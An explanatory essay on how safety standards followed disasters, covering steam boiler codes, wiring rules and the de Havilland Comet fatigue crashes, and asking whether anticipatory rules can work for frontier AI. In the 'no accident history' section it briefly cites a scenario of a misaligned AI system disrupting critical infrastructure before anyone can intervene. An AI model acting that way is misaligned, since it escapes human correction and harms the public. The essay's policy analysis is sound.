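# Safety standards after disasters, and risks with no accident history

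## What does it mean for a safety standard to follow a disaster?

A safety standard is a technical document that says how to design, build, test or run something so that it does not injure people. Many of the best-known standards, such as those for steam boilers, electrical wiring, aircraft and chemical plants, date from the years after explosions, fires and crashes had killed people in public view. In a few fields, people wrote the rules before any accident of the kind they feared had happened. It is now an open question whether that can work for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

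Steam boilers are a typical example of a safety standard following a disaster. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the building collapsed and burned. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in The Locomotive, the journal of the company that had insured and inspected the boiler, counted 58 dead and 117 injured. Another explosion followed in 1906 at a shoe factory in Lynn. According to ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the two explosions led the governor to demand action in his inaugural address. The state then passed a boiler law, though sources differ on the year. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015) gives 1907, ASME gives 1909, and the state archive lists the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of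 Steam Boilers* (1908). Ohio drafted its own law in 1911, and in 1915 ASME published a national code, known as the 1914 edition. By the early 2000s, according to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of later versions by law.

### Standards, codes and regulations

Most of the documents in that story bound nobody when they were finished. Circular A-119 (Office of Management and Budget [OMB], 2020) tells US federal agencies how to use standards. Its definition of a standard covers any commonly and repeatedly used rules, conditions or guidelines for products and production methods. This includes dimensions, test methods, labels and definitions of terms, but not codes of ethics.

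A consensus standard is a technical document that a committee of the affected parties agrees on. Compliance is voluntary until a law or contract requires it. ASME's *Standards & Certification FAQ* defines consensus as substantial agreement among the groups that the standard directly and materially affects, a definition it takes from the American National Standards Institute, which accredits American standards bodies. Substantial agreement requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity, and the committee has to consider every objection and try to resolve it. An ASME committee can include manufacturers, users, insurers, consultants, universities, testing laboratories and government regulators, and no single group may dominate. The finished standard therefore reflects what the affected groups would accept as well as what engineers thought safe.

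ASME acknowledges that people often use "code" and "standard" interchangeably. Cameron (2016), in *The ASME Code Process for a Code Case*, defines a code as a standard that a government has adopted or a contract requires. A regulation is a rule that a public authority issues under statutory powers, and it binds everyone within its scope.

Massachusetts can turn a voluntary standard into law. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules*, a state board may write its own rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization". Once the fire marshal has filed them with the state secretary, they have "the force of law". The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules, in *522 CMR 2.00*, adopts the 2019 edition of ASME's rules for power boilers in a single sentence, so volunteers on an engineering committee have in effect drafted state law. Because the regulation names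 the edition, a later revision does not automatically replace it. OMB similarly lets federal agencies keep an older version of a standard where the new one would add costs that its benefits do not justify.

Standards can also be enforced through insurance. The same Massachusetts regulation requires insurers to send the state a report within 14 days of each boiler inspection, and to report immediately any boiler they have refused or stopped insuring, with the reasons. An inspector who finds a boiler dangerous removes its certificate, and the owner may not run it until the state issues a valid one. A buyer can also enforce a standard by contract, without any public authority, by making compliance a condition of purchase.

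Courts can also give weight to a standard that nobody has formally adopted. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that this already holds for voluntary AI standards in the United States, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. They cite a 1932 case in which the court held that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though doing so was common practice. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the cost of the lost cargo. But if a court can demand more than customary practice, a firm that meets a standard its own industry wrote may still lose a negligence case.

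The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of the officials who enforce boiler rules, disagrees. It argues in *NB-132* that guidelines "do little to protect the public unless they are mandated by law". This view is unsurprising in a document that offers model rules to places that have none, but a purely voluntary standard does leave out the operators least inclined to follow it.

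### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

A prescriptive rule states what to build or do. Before 1905, Massachusetts required every boiler to have a fusible plug, a fitting filled with tin or another metal that melts at a low temperature. The plug is placed so that water covers it as long as the level is safe. If the water drops too far, the furnace heat melts the plug, and the escaping steam lowers the pressure and alerts the engineer. Investigators found the Brockton boiler's plug unmelted after the explosion, so the water level had been safe. The Locomotive attributed the explosion to a crack hidden between two overlapping plates, which a fusible plug could not guard against.

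A goal-setting rule states the required safety result and leaves the operator to show how it will be met. For example, South Carolina's Boiler Safety Act of 2005, which the National Board printed in full, lets an owner get a permit for a boiler of unusual design by demonstrating, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it will provide "an equivalent degree of safety" to a boiler that follows the regulations. The act does not say how to achieve this, but it measures safety against the ordinary rules, so somebody still has to write those. Equivalence is also harder to check than the presence of a plug, which an inspector can confirm in minutes, because an engineer has to make the case and the agency has to be competent to reject it.

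### Accidents, near misses and precursors

An accident is an unintended event that causes death, injury or serious damage. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as when a boiler's water runs low but the plug melts in time. A precursor is a smaller failure that shares part of the causal path of a larger accident. For example, a boiler seam that cracks right through at one point and leaks is a precursor of an explosion. The leak is useful because inspectors in 1905 could find such a crack only after it had pierced the plate or reached a rivet hole.

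The Brockton boiler apparently gave no warning of that kind. Its insurer's inspector had passed it in December 1904, and it stood idle from then until the day before it burst. The insurer had good reason to stress how well the crack was hidden, but state inspectors and men from other insurance companies also testified at the inquest that it was well hidden. Yet boilers of its type had a long record of lap-joint cracks, which The Locomotive called "well-known sources of danger".

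An accident record may also be blank only because nobody had to report accidents. When campaigners pressed South Carolina for a boiler law, they had few accident figures to show the legislature, because without such a law reporting wasn't required.

### Three meanings of "no accident history"

Technologies that truly have no accident history can pose very different risks. The mildest case is a new technology whose first accident would be local, such as the jet airliner in 1952. A crash would kill the people on board, and perhaps some on the ground, but investigators could study the wreckage and the industry could change the design. Such a crash would be a survivable precedent, meaning a first accident that leaves people and institutions able to learn from it. A local accident can still be large, as Brockton shows. Waiting for such an accident means that people die, but it does provide information.

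Other hazards have had precursors but no full accident. Commercial nuclear reactors started out this way. According to ASME, their designers saw that a reactor vessel had much in common with a steam pressure vessel, and they relied on the existing boiler and pressure vessel rules until ASME published a section on nuclear vessels in 1963. Decades of boiler explosions had taught engineers a good deal about metal under pressure but almost nothing about radioactive material drifting over a town. In such cases, people disagree about how much of the path to a large accident the small ones share. Congress also had to address liability for an event with no commercial record, and in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 it capped the industry's liability at the most insurance the industry could obtain. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits what victims can recover without limiting the damage.

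The hardest situation is a hazard whose first full accident could destroy the capacity to learn from it. The accident might kill the people who would have written the rule, or break the institutions that would have enforced it. Trial and error then fails, however good the investigators are, because there is no survivable precedent to learn from. Some of the gravest claims about AI are of this kind. Kierans and colleagues describe a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, disrupting critical infrastructure before anyone can intervene, and they want liability discussed as soon as the risk is visible. Even widespread disruption, however, falls short of destroying the ability to learn. It is also easy to claim that a hazard belongs in this class, because there has been no accident to test the claim against.

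### Why the order of events proves little

Boiler explosions were once so common that almost any boiler law would have come soon after one, so the timing alone doesn't explain why a law was passed. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions in the United States in 1880 alone, and more than 2,000 in the society's first decade, or roughly one every two days. Almost none of them led to a national code. The number of deaths can't fully explain which explosions did, because the steamship *Sultana*'s boilers exploded in 1865 and killed more than 1,500 people, far more than at Brockton, without leading to a national code.

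The law passed after the Brockton explosion also extended an existing system. Massachusetts had passed *An Act To Regulate Steam Engineering* in 1895, and by the time of the Brockton inquest it had state boiler inspectors to call as witnesses. ASME's *Engineering History* states that no state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century, which may be true of a full construction code.

Commercial motives make it harder to say that the national boiler code simply followed disasters. Once several states had codes, a boiler that failed to meet a state's requirements could not be used there, and the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Century Jurisdiction* describes compliance as difficult and expensive for manufacturers. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an advocate of uniform laws who had seen one boiler with twenty-two stamps on it.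 According to ASME, the ASME president who proposed the code committee in 1911 also headed a boiler company. Manufacturers had good reason to want one set of rules, although the conflicting state rules they disliked came partly from laws passed after explosions.

South Carolina's Boiler Safety Act shows why timing alone cannot establish that an accident caused a law. A boiler explosion in Columbia killed an operator, Tommy Jarvis, on 30 March 2005, and the act became law seven weeks later, on 18 May, but the bill had already passed the state senate when he died. It was the twentieth attempt in thirty years, and according to the National Board, it advanced because its drafters had met the main objectors and left out pressure vessels. After the accident, the Jarvis family helped speed the bill through the house. When the governor was reportedly leaning towards a veto, they and other supporters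 telephoned his office, and he let the bill become law without his signature. The accident probably affected whether and when the bill became law, but had little to do with its contents. The National Board had lobbied for the bill and may overstate its own part, but the order of the votes does not rest on its account.

Better evidence that a disaster caused a standard comes from what officials said when they acted and from whether the new rule addresses what failed. The governor's address is evidence of the first kind for Massachusetts. The case for Ohio is weaker because ASME traces Ohio's law to the example of Massachusetts, so any influence from the Brockton disaster was indirect.

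A standard is reactive if past losses prompted its adoption, and anticipatory if it was adopted before the kind of accident it is meant to prevent had ever occurred. Some standards are partly reactive and partly anticipatory.

| Field | Loss, or feared loss | Main rules | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Brockton explosion, 1905 | Massachusetts law, about 1908; ASME code, 1914–15 | Reactive |
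| Electrical wiring | Building fires, 1880s and 1890s | US National Electrical Code, 1897 | Reactive |
| Jet airliners | Crashes of the de Havilland Comet, 1954 | Fatigue and fail-safe requirements, later 1950s | Reactive |
| US air traffic | Collision over the Grand Canyon, 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Reactive |
| Chemical plants | Flixborough, 1974; Seveso, 1976; Bhopal, 1984 | European directive, 1982; US process safety rule, 1992 | Reactive |
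| Planetary protection | Spacecraft carrying life between worlds | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Anticipatory |
| Genetic engineering | Escape of an altered organism | Asilomar conference, 1975; US guidelines, 1976 | Anticipatory |
| Nuclear reactors | Large release of radioactive material | US liability act, 1957; ASME vessel rules, 1963; changes after Three Mile Island, 1979 | Mixed |
| Encryption | A quantum computer able to break current ciphers | US post-quantum standards, 2024 | Anticipatory |
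| Frontier AI | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | EU AI Act, 2024 | Mixed |

Nuclear reactors are a mixed case because the early rules came before any accident at a commercial plant, and regulators rewrote them after later accidents. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) has had incidents but no catastrophe, and its rules are based on both harm that has occurred and harm that people fear.

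## How did boiler and electrical codes come out of explosions and fires?

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire heats water under pressure. The pressure keeps the water liquid well above its normal boiling point, which rises to about 170°C at 100 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. If the shell tears open, the pressure drops at once and the water is too hot to stay liquid. Roughly an eighth of it flashes into steam, which takes up some 1,600 times the space of the water it came from. Most of the explosion's energy therefore comes from the hot water rather than the steam already in the boiler. At Brockton in 1905, the explosion threw most of the boiler 211 feet, according to The Locomotive. The National Board reports that investigators compared the explosion's force to 300 kilograms of dynamite.

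A boiler shell tears when the stress in its plates exceeds their strength. In a thin cylinder, the stress around the shell equals the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the plate thickness. The Brockton boiler was 72 inches across with plates three-eighths of an inch thick, so each pound per square inch of steam pressure put 96 pounds per square inch of stress on the plates. A stuck safety valve can let the pressure rise too high, and corrosion or cracking can weaken the plates with age. On early steamboats the usual problem was low water, which left metal exposed to the fire until it softened and gave way.

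### Steamboats and the first federal rules

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain why the great majority of steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped. Crews kept the fire going to avoid raising steam again. Rivermen knew that explosions were associated with low water in the boiler, but they didn't know why.

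The first responses were weak. After the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor in 1824 and killed 13 people, a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers failed in the House. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but these laws could cover only travel within each state, and Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls them "virtually ineffective".

In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians usually count this as the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team tested popular theories about why boilers exploded, and blew up boilers in a quarry. It found that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into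 explosive hydrogen and oxygen. It also found that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. Injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, although many people believed the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. The findings reached few of the people who ran boilers, because the institute printed only 500 copies of the report besides the version in its journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

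The Senate passed a boiler bill early in 1838. The House acted only after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April and killed 151 people, so the disaster sped up a bill already moving through Congress. Something similar happened in South Carolina in 2005. Opponents had argued about what caused explosions, but *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard law student's paper, ranks doubts about Congress's power over private property as the most serious obstacle.

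The 1838 act was the first federal safety regulation. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who could not have an interest in making engines or boilers. But the act gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler, and their only income was the five dollars the owner paid for each inspection. Langlois and colleagues describe many of the inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also relied on the courts, by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence and making crew members liable for manslaughter. In 1853 the federal circuit court for the Southern District of New York held in *United States v. Farnham* that prosecutors did not have to show wilful misconduct by a captain. Few victims sued, partly because most steamboat owners had too little money to be worth suing.

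Congress replaced this system for passenger boats in 1852. Inspectors now worked for a federal service under nine supervisors, and the government paid for the inspections (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). They tested each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits without exploding. The act also capped working pressure at 110 psi, required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and authorized inspectors to license engineers. Some of the new equipment caused trouble. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes how working engineers fought one device, the Evans safety guard.

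The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the act. The rates that Langlois and colleagues use imply far fewer deaths, about 150 on the western rivers in 1851 and 240 in all of 1852. The larger figure may include eastern boats or deaths from other causes.

Their series also gives the best evidence on whether the acts worked. Deaths from explosions fell from 1.15 per million person-miles in 1830, the worst year, to 0.12 in 1852 and 0.04 in 1860. The 1838 act made no measurable difference. In the eight years after the 1852 act, explosions averaged about 0.0024 per million person-miles, compared with about 0.0064 had the earlier trend continued. The paper is a first draft with only 36 years of data, and a break in the trend in 1854 or 1856 also fits, though less well. Better equipment was spreading at about the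 same time, including the "doctor" pump, which fed the boiler even when the boat was docked.

In 1966 the historian John G. Burke argued that federal regulation replaced a system that had failed. Langlois and colleagues reply that travel was already becoming safer per mile long before 1852. Their figures support this, but by their projection there would have been more than two and a half times as many explosions without the 1852 act and whatever else changed in those years.

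The stronger act did not prevent the deadliest steamboat explosion. In April 1865 the *Sultana* was carrying Union soldiers home from Confederate prisons, with far more people aboard than its licence allowed, when its boilers burst on the Mississippi near Memphis. The law already required inspections, pressure tests and licensed engineers on passenger boats, so the problem was more poor enforcement than a missing rule. There were still no federal rules for boilers on land.

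### From insurers' specifications to a national code

Insurers set the first widely shared standards for boilers on land. The model came from Britain, where the government did not regulate factory boilers until 1902. In 1859 an engineer from a boiler owners' association in Manchester helped found a company that inspected and insured boilers. *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* (Fressoz) reports that the company charged 17 shillings a year for inspection and only 3 for insurance. British insurers inspected each boiler five times a year, once from the inside. In the 1860s about 2 in 10,000 inspected boilers exploded each year, compared with about 6 in 10,000 British boilers overall. Careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance, which would account for some of that gap.

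The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. It wrote construction standards in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them a year later, according to the National Board's chronology. American boiler makers thus had a common but voluntary specification sixteen years before the Brockton explosion. According to Fressoz, Hartford never won enough customers to cut the risk as the British insurers had.

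The Brockton explosion also showed the limits of inspection, because an inspector from Hartford, its insurer, had passed the boiler. The boiler's plates overlapped at a joint called a lap seam, which kept the shell from being perfectly round. In a shell like this, every rise in pressure bends the plates slightly at the joint, and a hidden crack can grow. After the inquest, the district attorney blamed no one at the factory but held "the man who devised this particular type of boiler" morally responsible. In the National Board's retelling, the factory's chief engineer had distrusted the old boiler and used it only reluctantly. The Locomotive, the insurer's own journal, did not mention this.

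The boiler was also only one cause of the deaths at Brockton, and a boiler law could not address the others. About 200 of the 400 workers were in the part of the building that collapsed, and fire then reached many who were trapped. The factory had open gas jets and oil-soaked wooden floors, and the falling walls broke the sprinkler pipes.

After the Lynn explosion, Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and chose John A. Stevens, a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board, to chair it. The National Board lists seven other members: an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer, two boiler manufacturers and a mechanical engineer. Nobody on the list represented the factories that ran boilers or the people who worked near them.

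According to ASME, some engineers and company officials called the code too regulatory or too complicated, and some manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure. Railroad managers wanted separate inspection requirements for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, attacked the code in a 1914 letter to the society.

The first edition, which ran to 114 pages, addressed the Brockton defect by banning lap seams along the length of any shell more than 36 inches across. Larger boilers had to have butt joints, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted cover straps. The code also gave a formula for a boiler's maximum working pressure: the strength of the plate, times its thickness, times the strength of the joint as a fraction of the plate's, divided by the radius and by a safety factor of five. A new boiler built to the code therefore had to be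 strong enough, by calculation, to hold five times its working pressure.

States wrote ASME's boiler code into law one at a time. The last, South Carolina, passed its boiler act ninety years after the first edition came out. By 2001 the code had grown to more than 16,000 pages.

Much of this history comes from ASME and the National Board, and both have reason to present the code as a success. In *Risk and the American Engineering Profession*, Ferguson (1987) knew of only one critical history of codes and standards, by Bruce Sinclair, and described the rest as promotional or ceremonial.

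### Explosions before and after the code

American boilers were certainly dangerous before the code. Fressoz gives these yearly rates for 1882–92:

| Country | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Explosions per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| France | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| United Kingdom | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| United States | 29 | 20 |

The code's effect on the American rate is much harder to determine. ASME calls the later safety record of equipment built to its rules "outstanding", but gives no rate per boiler to compare with the older figures. The technology was also changing. Steel replaced wrought iron, and welding eventually replaced riveted seams. Newer boilers heated the water in narrow tubes, which can hold the same pressure with thinner walls. Power stations let factories run their machines on electric motors, so fewer people worked next to a boiler. Fressoz attributes part of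 the high American rate to sawmills deep in the forest that ran cheap machinery with little supervision, and the decline of such mills would have lowered the rate regardless of the code.

The best case for the code is therefore that it banned a joint that had killed people and that inspectors could not check, and that state laws extended the ban to manufacturers who would not have given up the joint voluntarily. This is narrower than the usual claim that the code ended the explosions.

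### France regulated before its first explosion

France is the main exception to the pattern of boiler rules following explosions. It had only about two hundred steam engines at the start of the 1820s, and according to Fressoz none had exploded when the government acted in 1823. The interior minister had heard of explosions in Britain and the United States and decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes, which would have kept them out of the cities. Industrialists protested, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a compromise.

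The academy's commission, whose members included Laplace and Ampère, proposed a safety valve out of the workers' reach and two plates of an alloy that would melt if the steam grew too hot. State mining engineers were to check every boiler once a year. In 1828 an official circular added a formula for the minimum thickness of the plates:

t = 0.018 d (n − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the thickness in millimetres, *d* the diameter in centimetres and *n* the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across working at five atmospheres needed plates 10.2 mm thick. The French rules were meant to give a safety factor of ten, twice the figure ASME later chose.

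These rules came before any French accident but after accidents elsewhere, so a government can evidently learn from deaths in other countries. France had good reasons to regulate early. It had so few engines that imposing a standard cost little. Britain already had thousands of boilers in 1817, when its parliament first considered regulation, and would have had to condemn old equipment or exempt it and give its owners an unfair advantage. French industrialists also benefited, because a boiler that met the state's standard was harder for neighbours to challenge in court.

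The early start did not make French boilers much safer in the long run. In the 1860s French and British boilers exploded at about the same rate, although Britain had no rules for factory boilers. British boilers under insurance inspection exploded far less often than the average in either country. In the figures for 1882–92 the two countries' explosion rates were again almost the same, but French boilers killed about twice as many people. The comparison is rough because nobody knows exactly how many boilers Britain had.

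Fressoz attributes the weakness to poor maintenance. The mining engineers came once a year, looked only at the outside and mostly checked that the compulsory devices were present. Some of these devices also caused problems. An industrial society in Mulhouse refused to lock away the second safety valve, because nobody could then tell whether it had stuck. France dropped the thickness rule in 1865 and came to rely on inspection by owners' associations, much as Britain did. Early rules appear to have worked better for gas storage. The first gasworks in Paris were well ahead of London's, where some operators stored gas in huge sacks or old beer barrels, and London did not set up a comparable inspection system until 1872.

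### Wiring rules and many small fires

Wiring rules have no founding disaster comparable to Brockton. The first in the United States appeared in New York in 1881, according to Castlebri's *Electrical Codes*, which is unreliable on some later dates. The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, which met in New York in March 1896, are better evidence for the early rules. William Brophy, who represented both fire engineers and electric light companies, described an attempt in 1890 to write a national code. A joint committee of insurers and electrical firms started by collecting the rules that state and local insurance boards already enforced. It finished the code, and insurers' associations around the country accepted it. But the committee never met again, and the insurers went on revising the rules without the electrical companies.

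In between came the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where a young engineer named William Henry Merrill inspected the wiring. He founded what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) the next year, to test electrical products for insurers. Accounts of what happened at the fair conflict:

- Case Western Reserve's *Safety through Science* attributes the laboratory to one large fire.
- Popular Electronics' *Behind the UL Label* (1955) describes frequent small fires from lamps and wiring, with Merrill answering every alarm.
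- UL's successor, in UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, maintains that the fair had no major electrical fire.

The last two accounts are compatible. There was one deadly fire, in July 1893, but *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, a UL-sponsored article in Scientific American, traces it to a badly designed smokestack on a refrigerated building. The single-fire version probably comes from confusing that disaster with the electrical fires. The insurers were most likely worried about a steady run of small losses and the prospect of many more as electric light spread. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between UL Then and Now* dates the laboratory's first test, of a non-combustible insulating material, to 24 March 1894.

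The opening speakers at the 1896 conference asked for uniform rules and named no particular fire. The president of the National Electric Light Association complained that his members often had to throw out large stocks of material because the rules had changed. The delegates came from insurers, telegraph companies, General Electric, Westinghouse and the architects' institute, among others. According to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*, the committee sent its draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe before settling the final text. The result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* (1897). The underwriters already had a "National Electrical Code" for 1896, which Pierce and Richardson had printed in a handbook.

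Insurers could enforce the code without waiting for a legislature, because factory owners who wanted insurance had good reason to comply. In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised their members to write the code into every contract for electrical work. The contractor also had to use fittings from the insurers' approved list, which they revised every three months.

This kind of rule-making suits fires caused by many small faults. An insurer with thousands of policies sees the same bad joint or overloaded wire repeatedly, and can write a rule against it long before it kills dozens of people at once. The National Electrical Code is therefore a reactive standard that came from recurring faults rather than a disaster. It is harder to say how many fires the code prevented. FM's *Understanding electrical fires* cites estimates that electrical malfunctions cause about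 31,600 home fires and 7,400 commercial fires a year in the United States. Those figures cannot show the code's effect, because there is no comparable count from the 1890s and far more wiring is now in use.

The insurers' code also addressed only the kind of loss they insured, which was fire. The federal Bureau of Standards later had to write a separate electrical safety code to accompany it, with help from casualty insurers and electrical workers.

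## What did the Comet crashes change in the certification of aircraft?

An airliner's cabin is a pressure vessel, like a boiler, but with far thinner walls. On 2 May 1952, the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the Comet kept its cabin at up to 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) above the pressure outside. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), this difference was about 50 percent greater than in other airliners. The cabin stretched slightly on every climb and shrank back on every descent.

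Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. The crashes changed certification, the process by which a regulator decides whether a type of aircraft is safe to fly, but later accidents showed that the new rules also had gaps.

### Why a pressurised cabin wears out

Metal fatigue is cracking caused by repeated loads, even loads that the metal could easily carry once. The closer the stress is to the metal's breaking strength, the fewer repetitions it takes before the metal cracks. Steel can bear a low enough stress indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally have no such safe level.

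The stress around a cabin follows the same formula as for a boiler shell: pressure times radius, divided by thickness. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, give the Comet's diameter as 10 feet 3 inches and its skin thickness as 0.036 inches around the windows. The stress there was therefore:

8.25 × 61.5 / 0.036 ≈ 14,100 psi

In most of the cabin the skin was 0.028 inches thick, which gives a stress of about 18,100 psi. Both figures exclude the support that the internal frames and stiffeners gave the skin. Each psi of cabin pressure put about 1,700 psi of stress on the skin near the windows, compared with 96 psi in the Brockton boiler. The alloy's breaking strength was about 65,000 psi, so the margin still looked generous.

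A hole in the skin reduces that margin. The load that the missing metal would have carried passes around the hole and concentrates at the corners. This stress concentration is worse at a tight corner than at a gentle curve. The Comet's windows were nearly rectangular, with corners of three-inch radius. De Havilland calculated a stress of 28,000 psi near the corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. Investigators later estimated the peak at the edge at about 43,000 psi, or two-thirds of the breaking strength. Rivet and bolt holes near the corners raised the local stress further.

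### The test that misled de Havilland

British and international rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage, and to be designed for twice its working pressure. De Havilland went further and tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness requirements, believed that a cabin that survived this test would never fail from fatigue in service.

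Before the Comet entered service, de Havilland pressurized a 26-foot front section of the cabin about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, then another 2,000 times to slightly above the working pressure. By 1953 engineers had begun to doubt that strength tests protected well enough against fatigue. In June the board proposed a test of 15,000 cycles at above the working pressure, to allow for variation between cabins of the same design.

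In July de Havilland tested the same front section again, applying the working pressure about 16,000 more times. By September a fatigue crack that started at the corner of a window had ended the test. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so it took the result as proof of an ample margin.

The earlier overload, at twice the working pressure, stressed the window corners enough to stretch the alloy permanently. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. Ordinary pressure then had to overcome that squeeze before it could pull the corners apart, so the peak stress was lower than in a new cabin. Engineers call this permanent stretching cold-working, and no Comet in airline service had undergone it.

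The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls the reuse of the test section the company's "significant misstep". The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's court of inquiry was more cautious and called the overload at least a partial explanation. A stiff bulkhead also closed the open end of the front section, near the windows, and could have changed the stresses around them.

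### Elba, Naples and the water tank

On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services, and a committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board considered vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, wing fatigue, weak window panels and an engine fire as possible causes. The committee thought an engine fire was the most likely. The board's chairman wrote that the modifications to the Comet would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested".

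Nobody on the committee suspected fatigue in the cabin, because de Havilland's flawed test, which had already misled people about the design, seemed to have ruled it out. Comets returned to service on 23 March, while much of the wreckage was still on the seabed. Sixteen days later G-ALYY broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people. The court blamed nobody for the return to service, because no country normally grounded a whole aircraft type after one unexplained accident.

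An earlier crash, near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killed 43 people and is often listed with the later ones. That Comet broke up in a violent thunderstorm, and an Indian court attributed the crash to severe gusts or the pilot's handling of the controls. The British court saw no sufficient reason to doubt that finding, and the official cause has never changed.

After the crash near Naples, the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, put another Comet, G-ALYU, into a specially built water tank. Its engineers filled both the cabin and the tank with water, as inspectors did when pressure-testing boilers, because a cabin bursting under compressed air would have released as much energy as a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. In each test cycle, they pressurised the cabin once and bent the wings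 as gusts would.

The cabin burst after 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real and 1,830 simulated. Published counts differ slightly. Captions in the court's report give 3,057, while *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) gives 1,231 service cycles and 1,825 in the tank. The cabin failed during a periodic check that raised the pressure to a third above its working level, but the court thought a few more ordinary cycles would have had the same effect.

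In the tank, the crack started at the corner of an escape hatch. On G-ALYP, it probably started at a bolt hole beside a small roof window that covered a radio aerial. An Italian fishing boat brought up that piece of skin in August 1954, and experts found signs of fatigue at the hole. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, lists the common story that a passenger window failed first among the myths about the Comet. The passenger windows did have the same weakness, however. In a later test of another Comet, G-ALYR, Atkinson and colleagues found fatigue cracks at nine windows and two escape hatches, but none at the aerial windows.

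The Naples wreckage lay in more than 3,000 feet of water, and searchers recovered very little of it. The court said only that it was "at least possible" that the cause was the same.

| Cabin | Loading | Pressure cycles |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | Overload, then pressure only | About 18,000 at failure |
| G-ALYR | Airline flights, then pressure only | First crack seen at 5,248; close to failure at 6,042 |
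| G-ALYU | Airline flights, then pressure and wing loads | About 3,060 at failure |
| G-ALYP (Elba) | Airline flights | 1,290 at failure |
| G-ALYY (Naples) | Airline flights | 900 at loss, cause unproven |

The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, Walter Tye, was not fully convinced by the explanation. He thought it improbable that two cabins would fail at around 1,000 flights if a typical life was 3,000. The Farnborough engineers replied that the lives of identical structures under high stress usually vary by a factor of at least nine. The three Comets were well within that range.

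The G-ALYR test helps explain why de Havilland's section lasted so long. G-ALYR had never had the overload, but its cabin was tested in the tank under pressure alone and lasted about twice as long as G-ALYU's. Atkinson and colleagues attribute this largely to the missing flight and landing loads. De Havilland's test had left out the same loads, so the overload probably explains only part of its misleading result. One specimen of each kind is too few to show how large that part is.

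### Two different rules in 1956

The British rule addressed the testing error by requiring manufacturers, from July 1956, to run the fatigue test on a whole cabin that had never been through a strength test, according to the FAA's case study. The Air Registration Board had already said in 1954 that it would want at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests.

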